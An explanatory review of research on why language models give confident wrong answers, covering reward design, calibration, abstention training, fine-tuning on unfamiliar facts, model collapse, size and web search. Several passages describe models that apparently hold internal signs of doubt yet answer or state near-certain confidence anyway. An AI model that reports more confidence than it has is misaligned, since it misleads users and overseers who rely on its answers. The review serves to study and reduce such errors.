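OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training. Both results predate current reasoning models, whose training uses much more reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how verifiable-reward training affects a model's confidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions.

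One version of the model earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence, q, and its reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, the squared error between stated confidence and outcome. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

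If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². A model with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.04 if it states 20%, and −0.6 if it states 100%. The reward also favors accuracy, since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19 even if the model stated 50%. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0%, for a reward of 0.

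The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average on six other tests, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The AUROC is for stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

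Rewarding correctness alone worsened calibration only on tests other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA the ECE fell, probably because the model got more answers right. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and almost exactly 100% elsewhere, as they would if its stated confidence were near 100% for every answer. The pattern was the same in an experiment with mathematics problems, where rewarding correctness alone lowered the ECE from 0.39 to 0.26 in mathematics but raised it from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects. Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered the ECE to 0.10 in mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

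The correctness-only model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at spotting errors. Damani and colleagues also tested the token probabilities of the same model's answers, which had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on the other tests. On those questions, the token probabilities contained some information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not. In mathematics, token probabilities were little better than chance, at 0.52, but a probe reached 0.65.

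When the model trained only for correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty first, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Training with the Brier score reduced the error much more, but the resulting model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tests. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100%.

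The Brier term also does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20%, while an abstention earns nothing if it is scored as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The share of errors could therefore stay the same, although a guess labelled as 20% likely is no longer presented as fact. A developer would still need to set a threshold for answering and train the model to follow it. The small models in Moon's experiments did not follow one even when given the probability.

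Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, rewarded abstention directly. Their models reason, judge whether the reasoning is reliable, and then answer or abstain. Training rewards an accurate judgment, and rewards "I don't know" only if none of 16 attempts at the question gives the right answer. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B judged 41% of its wrong answers to be reliable before training and 11% afterwards. The model still answered 94% of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 79% to 91%.

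This suggests that even a small model can learn to use information about its own errors, but the tests covered mathematics and common sense, not obscure facts. Sixteen failures also don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will fail all 16 attempts 19% of the time, and the training will then reward it for abstaining on a question it can sometimes answer.

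### Stated confidence in newer models

Some recent models judge how likely they are to be right about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical puzzles, calculations, the exact words of well-known books, and unknowable details such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that guesses at random among the four options and always states 25% confidence averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

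Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the worst score (0.367), even though it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. Within each generation, larger models did better. Brier scores also improve with accuracy, so these differences do not reflect calibration alone.

Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, but it gave wrong answers to a third of the AA-Omniscience questions, even though the instructions favoured admitting ignorance. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a model may give sensible probabilities when asked for them and still answer questions it is unsure about when it could abstain.

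GPT-5.2's results support the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs and found that GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and was almost perfectly calibrated at the highest confidence level. Yet it seldom abstained on AA-Omniscience at its highest reasoning setting.

Gemini's calibration on the proofs improved between versions, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.27 for Gemini 3 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Among the AA-Omniscience questions Gemini did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly also fell, and Google may have changed something that affected both. Gemini 3 had the second-best results on the proofs but was poorly calibrated, so the researchers suggest that better-calibrated models may have had training aimed at confidence. They do not know how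 the developers trained the models.

GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models answered questions as agents, working in several steps. Sol's average stated confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. It rated its confidence between 90% and 100% on almost every answer, so the ratings did little to help identify the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Sol also almost never abstained on AA-Omniscience. Without its token probabilities or internal activity, we can't tell whether it has no internal signal that an answer may be wrong or has one and doesn't report it.

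Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on calibration. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported before and after solving problems. Confidence reported afterwards was often more accurate, but on logic problems Sonnet's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

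Sonnet could still separate right answers from wrong ones, though less well, and its overall confidence moved further from its accuracy. The researchers think long reasoning can create false certainty. On TriviaQA, the models were better calibrated and their confidence changed less between the two readings. These results give little reason to think that reasoning greatly damages calibration on factual recall, the kind of task on which o3's rise in false answers attracted attention.

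### Familiar names and missing facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that may determine whether a model answers a question. Researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, by examining its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the output changed.

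Haiku declines to answer by default, because a user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress this group, and the model answers basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate those features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

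The mechanism can misfire if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to answer when asked about a less well-known researcher.

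In the Karpathy example, the model's signal tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model knew the requested fact. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models guess more about obscure real works than about invented ones. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model seem better at recognising its limits than it is.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports similar features for known and unknown names and traces them back to the base model. Adjusting these features in the chatbot could make it refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning for chat seems to have linked the existing features to refusal. Later training that always rewards answering might weaken this link and leave the features intact, but neither study tested that.

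Both studies concern small or older models. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also needed strong interventions to change Haiku's answers. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the mechanism must have other parts.

### Errors without a warning sign

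Some errors may produce no internal sign of error. A model that learned a false date from its training data, or confused two people with similar names, could recall the error as readily as a fact. Honesty training would not fix such errors, because the model would have no signal of them to report.

Damani and colleagues' probe results are the strongest evidence here that the signal can be weak. Their probe on the model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on other tests, barely above chance. A second language model, trained to judge the answers, scored 0.66 on HotpotQA. It learned from examples of right and wrong answers, so its higher score does not show that the first model had the same information.

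However, the probe's failure does not prove that there was nothing to find. It read only the model's final layer, and token probabilities from the same model gave an AUROC of 0.72. Gao and colleagues' H-neurons also predicted errors on TriviaQA better than chance.

The signal also generalises poorly across subjects. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor was much better on trivia than on story completion, and the H-neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi found in one field worked poorly in another. A model might therefore detect its likely errors on the kinds of question its developers trained it to decline, but remain confident in its wrong answers to other kinds.

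### Which failure fits newer models?

Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of commercial models, but changes in how often the models abstain provide indirect evidence. A model with no signal of its own uncertainty can abstain more often only by withholding right answers along with wrong ones. If Gemini 3 Pro had abstained at random on another 18% of the AA-Omniscience questions, its accuracy would have fallen by about 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained or gave partial answers on about another 18% of the questions, but its accuracy was less than a point lower.

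Z AI's GLM-5 likewise gave far fewer wrong answers than GLM-4.6 with almost the same accuracy. Both newer models must have been able to tell which answers were likely to be wrong, unless they learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers they lost by declining to answer more often. It would be a large coincidence if that had happened in two model families. Their predecessors may not have been able to tell as well, since the developers could have improved this ability in the meantime.

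The GPT-5.2 results avoid part of this difficulty because they come from one model tested at different levels of reasoning effort. Its stored knowledge was the same each time, so missing facts can't explain why it abstained less when it reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning either made the model more willing to guess or inflated its confidence, as happened with Sonnet on logic problems.

Most of the newer models that rarely abstain are therefore better described as having some information about their errors but answering anyway. This would also explain how o3 could abstain less than o1 while knowing slightly more, although none of these studies measured either model's confidence. But the information is incomplete, so a model that always acted on it would still make some confident mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon, which abstains readily, still gets about 7% of its attempted answers on AA-Omniscience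 wrong.

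## Do training data and model size explain the differences?

Even a model that can detect its own uncertainty can only give answers it has learned or can look up. Newer models might therefore make more false statements because they are smaller, were fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts, were trained on text written by other models, or draw on unreliable web pages. Size clearly affects how much factual knowledge current models have, and search can add errors from the web. The evidence on training data comes mostly from small experimental models, because leading developers do not publish the data they use.

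### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The conversations used for fine-tuning may contain facts that the base model did not learn in pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked it questions such as who founded a certain organisation, using ten different prompts for each question and collecting 17 answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

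The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0%, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 96% to 56% on facts that the base model had known reliably. In a statistical model of all the runs, learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

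Gekhman and colleagues also used the same facts to teach the model to abstain, by replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell only from 43% to 36%.

That result came from a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on facts they already knew that were not in the training set fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when the training set contained only facts they already knew. A method that keeps the model's output close to that of an earlier copy reduced the drop to about 2 points.

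The two papers explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a habit of giving answers without a basis. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A general habit of guessing should develop in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with identifiers.

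Interference explains why a model forgets facts it had learned, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether the model also became less likely to abstain. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. The researchers split the responses in a real fine-tuning dataset into individual claims and tested whether the base version of Qwen 3 4B could recall each one. It recalled about 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They then varied the share of recallable claims in the training responses, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same, and asked the resulting models for 500 short biographies.

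| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies refused (of 500) | Claims supported by Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 |

All three models had 302 refusals in their training data, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. Training on unfamiliar claims therefore seems to encourage guessing as well as forgetting. Reducing the share of known claims from half to none made little further difference, so the effect is not proportional. However, the model that refused most also gave the fewest correct claims in total.

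The problem could be worse in newer models if their fine-tuning data went further beyond what the base model knew. This could happen when a developer trains a small model on responses from a much larger one, or adds a new specialist subject. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that adding a new subject can be especially harmful. They trained models on invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as a person's university or year of birth. New facts did more damage when every fact of that kind was new than when the same number were mixed with familiar facts of that kind. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

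Developers can also undo the damage in later training. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from each stage of post-training. The model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after verifiable-reward training. The share of supported claims rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%. But that share hardly changed on a broader set of subjects.

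The effect also seems smaller with ordinary fine-tuning data. When Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7 points below its peak but less than 3 points below the base model's. Developers have known about the risk for years, and Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to the base model's existing knowledge. The mechanism is well supported in small models, but there is no evidence that the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data rose between, say, o1 and o3.

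### Text written by other models

Language models now write some of the web pages that developers use as training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. The result is a decline they call model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

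*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the main cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match the results. The new die can never produce a 2. The chance of losing the 2 is about 16% in the first round, and later rounds can lose other numbers. A fact that appears only a few times in a large collection of text is much more likely to be lost than a common one, because a sample of the model's output may not include it.

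Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next version on that dataset. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose by 20 to 28 points from 34 over nine generations without any of the original data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

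The result depends on replacing the original text. Performance declined only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of it in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated text accumulated alongside real text. The web is closer to this case, because older human writing stays available as new pages appear.

Developers also generate training text on purpose, and the results depend on the kind of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the dataset was large, replacing a third of the web text with rephrased web pages let models reach the same performance 5 to 10 times faster. Textbooks generated from scratch were less useful. With enough data, a mixture containing one-third textbooks did better than web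 text alone, but one containing two-thirds did worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise found that mixing generated text with original web text consistently worked better than using generated text alone.

These experiments don't establish an effect on hallucination. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they stated falsehoods, and trained on only one generation of synthetic data. They do report that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained heavily on synthetic text, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination. This acknowledgment makes a link plausible for models trained this way, but it is not a comparison between Phi-4 and an otherwise identical model.

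The amount of model-generated text online is probably growing, though estimates are uncertain. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that a model wrote or modified. A page with one edited paragraph would count, so the figure does not mean that models wrote three-quarters of the new text. The paper also notes that formal analyses of model collapse follow a single chain of models, while thousands of real models draw on shared data.

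Model collapse is an unlikely explanation for the errors of 2025. If it were already affecting the leading models, we would expect them to lose obscure facts first, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience than o1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did. Larger models or better human-written data could still be hiding some loss of rare facts.

A smaller problem could occur without collapse. If a model invents a reference and a journal prints it, a later model may learn the reference as though it were real. The later model would have little internal sign that its answer was wrong. The growing number of false references in published papers makes this more likely, but nobody outside the companies can check how many end up in training data.

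### Model size

OpenAI attributed part of o4-mini's poor result to its size, because small models tend to have less knowledge. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers of open models publish how many there are. Within a family of models, size clearly affects accuracy, though it is not the only influence. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered about three times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as one with 8 billion.

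The error rate when not correct does not follow size in the same way. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that the largest models hallucinate more because they never learned to say "I don't know". It cites June 2026 AA-Omniscience results in which DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) had a rate of 94% and GLM-5.2 (753 billion) had 28%. The very small MiniCPM5-1B later had a rate of 1%, which seems to fit this pattern.

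Other models do not fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues found a low rate for Llama 3.1 405B and a high one for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is less than a third of the size. On Bang and colleagues' questions, the rate more than doubled from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B. These two models are the same size, so something else must have caused the increase.

The size comparison between DeepSeek and GLM also depends on which parameters one counts. Both models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, 49 billion in DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 40 billion in GLM-5.2. These active counts are similar, yet the models' hallucination rates differ by 66 points. The post's parameter counts for GPT-5.5 and other closed models are guesses, since their developers do not publish the figures.

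Accuracy and the error rate when not correct can behave differently because more parameters let a model store more facts, while its training largely determines what it does when it lacks one. A larger model may also know a little about many more subjects. If a familiar name is enough to make it answer, as in Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, this partial knowledge could raise that error rate. This explanation is plausible but untested across models of different sizes.

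Because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, a larger model can have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers. A small model can also give few wrong answers if it abstains often. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. Its wrong answers made up 22% of all questions, less than half of GPT-5's share.

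Newer models could look worse if a developer replaced a large model with a smaller, cheaper one. Size probably contributed to the gap between o1 and o4-mini, but it is a poor explanation for o3, which gave more wrong answers than o1 but also slightly more correct ones.

### Errors copied from search results

Web search gives a model access to facts that it didn't learn or retain. In Fan and colleagues' tests, search substantially reduced hallucinations in answers that required citations. But a search engine may return a page that is wrong, and the model can then accurately repeat a false claim and cite a real source for it. A test that only checks the answer against the retrieved page would count it as correct even though it is false.

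An August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots were repeating more false claims and refusing fewer questions. Web access could contribute to both changes. With it, chatbots nearly always answer questions about recent events that they might otherwise decline, even when false reports on the topic are easy to find.

The fall in refusals alone would likely cause some increase in false answers. Suppose a chatbot declines 40 of 100 questions about the news, answers 45 correctly and gets 15 wrong. With search, it answers all 100 and gets 75 right and 25 wrong. The number of false answers rises by two-thirds, although a quarter of the chatbot's answers are wrong in both cases. To measure the effect of search itself, an auditor would have to ask the same chatbot the same questions with search turned on and off.

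AI-generated text may make search results less reliable over time. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* cites an estimate that AI-written text became about four times as common among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025. *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's responses collapse when it retrieves documents that it wrote itself. Unlike errors in training data, errors in retrieved pages can affect a model without retraining, as soon as the pages appear.

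AA-Omniscience does not allow search, so search cannot explain why o3 gave more wrong answers than o1 on that test. In ordinary use, the benefit of search depends partly on whether a model searches when it needs to. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit this kind of work, because they are better at identifying when to use a tool. An overconfident model may give a wrong answer without searching.

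## Which evidence tells the explanations apart?

The explanations for rising error rates overlap, but they lead to different predictions on four testable points. The table lists the predictions that follow if each explanation is the main cause.

| Explanation | Does knowledge or abstention change? | Do errors follow cues about what the user wants? | When does the change appear? | What happens if only the reward changes? |
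|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for user satisfaction | Abstention falls | Yes | During preference training | Errors fall when the reward depends on accuracy rather than approval |
| Grading by accuracy | Abstention falls | No | Wherever right-or-wrong scores guide training or the choice of a finished model | Errors fall when abstaining scores better than a wrong answer |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Abstention falls, and longer answers contain more errors | No | During verifiable-reward training | Errors fall if the model lacked practice at abstaining, but not if long reasoning itself causes them |
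| Loss of calibration | Abstention no longer singles out doubtful answers | No | During post-training | The model withholds right answers along with wrong ones |
| Training data and model size | Knowledge falls, though fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also reduces abstention | No | In the base model or during fine-tuning | Wrong answers turn into abstentions, but the model knows no more |

Grading by accuracy and reinforcement learning for reasoning are hard to separate because, as Ravikumar notes, a test such as GSM8K can be used both to train a model and to rank finished ones. Changing the reward in an experiment tests only the use in training.

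### Knowledge or willingness to answer

o3 was more accurate than o1 on PersonQA, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, which counts against a loss of knowledge as the main cause of its errors. But accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. On the likely reading of OpenAI's figures, o3 attempted 29 more of every hundred PersonQA questions than o1 and got 12 more right. If o1 would have got 12 of those 29 right by guessing, the two models know equally much. A better test of knowledge would make both models answer every question, and a second test would then let them abstain. The three tests above only measured the two together.

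### Cues about what the user wants

Only the user-satisfaction explanation predicts that errors will lean towards what the user wants to hear. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask factual questions that state no opinion, so o3's additional errors on them were not agreement with a mistaken user. Preference training could still have trained o3 to give any confident answer rather than admit ignorance, and a test that hints at the user's opinion would not detect that tendency.

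Researchers can separate fabrication from agreement by asking a question on its own and then again after the user states a false belief. Errors on the neutral version measure how often the model gets the fact wrong by itself, and the increase on the second version measures the effect of the stated belief. In the warmth experiment, the friendlier models made about two-thirds as many extra errors on neutral questions as they did after a false belief, so most of the gap did not depend on the user's belief. But the experiment used no user ratings and excluded most refusals, so it doesn't show how preference training affects abstention.

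Queen and Zou found that newer models invent far fewer citations but give more praise that follows a user's preferences. These opposite trends are evidence against growing pressure to please users being the only influence on both. That pressure could still be a cause if a second influence hid its effect on citations. Suppose it doubles a model's tendency to invent a reference when it has none to offer, but better knowledge makes that situation ten times rarer. Invented references would still fall by 80%. Developers could also have trained specifically against fake citations, which are easier to check than flattery. The two trends also come from different tasks, so they cannot replace a comparison of successive models on the same questions with and without a cue.

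### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models from successive stages of training, using a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A reliable model should ask for the weight or explain that it can't answer without it.

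The datasets cover six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Most of the datasets already existed. The researchers made three more by deleting the context from mathematics and science questions. They also included answerable questions to check whether models abstained too often, and found that this was rare.

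A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, counting caveats and requests for clarification as well as "I don't know". It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included the label showing whether the tested model should abstain, which could have biased its judgments, but the procedure was the same for every tested model.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared training stages using Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1, with a public version from each stage. The table gives, in percent, average accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

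| Latest stage of training | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| Preference training | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| Verifiable-reward training | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

Preference training increased abstention by 10 points in both model sizes, the opposite of what the user-satisfaction explanation predicts. The OLMo 3 models that Becker and colleagues tested also refused far more often after preference training. This training evidently doesn't always reduce abstention, although data from users who dislike hearing "I don't know" might have a different effect.

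The reasoning explanation predicts a fall in abstention after verifiable-reward training, but the observed fall is only one or two points. OLMo 3 refused slightly more often after the same stage. Neither result shows that this kind of training generally makes models abstain much less.

Comparing the stages also doesn't isolate the effect of each one, because each version inherits the effects of earlier training. The same stage might have a different effect in another order. Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark, which could account for some of the improvement. Results also varied by kind of question, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

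Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its distilled DeepSeek-R1 version, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. Accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points. *AbstentionBench* gives the average of these two drops in abstention, 24 percentage points, as its headline figure of 24%.

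However, both reasoning models learned from written examples of reasoning, not through reinforcement learning. Their results show that reasoning training can reduce abstention, but they cannot show that a right-or-wrong reward caused the reduction. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

DeepSeek-R1 itself is better evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning, because its training included a large amount of it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of unanswerable questions. R1 refused less often on every set (52%, 9% and 64%, against 58%, 31% and 72% for V3). But these are finished models whose training differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause of the gap.

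The reasoning models' intermediate steps often contained doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not act on it. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but it abstained as often as before or less. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when given an instruction describing when to do so. These findings are more consistent with a learned tendency to answer than with a complete loss of information about uncertainty.

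*AbstentionBench* has limited relevance to o3's errors, because abstaining when a question has no answer is a different ability from abstaining when the model can't recall the answer. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 64% and 66% of the benchmark's unanswerable questions. On Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, however, Llama 3.3 abstained less than half as often as Llama 3.1. A newer model can therefore guess much more about obscure facts without getting worse at identifying unanswerable questions.

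### Paying a model to abstain

The most direct evidence on rewards comes from experiments that change the reward but keep the model and training questions the same. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. One version earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for anything else, including abstaining. The other was scored the same way, except that it got 0 for abstaining.

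When a group contains a wrong answer and an abstention, the first reward gives both −1, so training doesn't favor either one. The second reward gives the abstention a higher score, which makes it more likely. If most responses in a group are right, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table gives the average results, in percent, for tests without supplied documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

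| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| | Abstention scores the same as an error | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Abstention scores 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | RLHF | 21.8 | 62.5 | 15.7 |
| | Abstention scores the same as an error | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
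| | Abstention scores 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Training that treated abstentions as errors almost eliminated abstentions. Both models gave about 5 more right answers per hundred questions and 9 or 10 more wrong ones. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA looks similar. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore produce this pattern, though the experiment cannot show that they did so in o3.

The reward that distinguished abstentions from errors had the opposite effect, and the models did not abstain at random. If the Llama model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had randomly withheld 48.5% of its answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 36.7% to 18.9%. The model trained to abstain got 31.0% right, so it must have had useful information about which answers were doubtful, as the calibration studies also suggest.

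RLHF increased abstention in Llama and barely changed it in Qwen. This is more evidence that preference training doesn't always make a model guess, but training on different preferences could change the result.

When Llama was given documents, the right-or-wrong reward reduced its wrong answers from 54% to 48%, because the model gave many more right ones. The other reward reduced them to 19%. Accuracy grading therefore does the most harm when the model lacks the information and has to guess.

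### How much credit an abstention gets

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. If an abstention scores r, a model should answer when its confidence is above

(1 + r) / 2

The table compares this threshold with the behaviour of two small models. The three figures in each of the last two columns are the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

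| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with an "I don't know" option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model had a reason to abstain, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At 0.3, a model should still answer when it is more than 65% sure, but Granite abstained on everything. Qwen did not, and its wrong answers fell by 17 points from their starting level, but so did its right answers. At 0, Qwen's wrong answers stayed at 27%, so its additional abstentions replaced only right answers.

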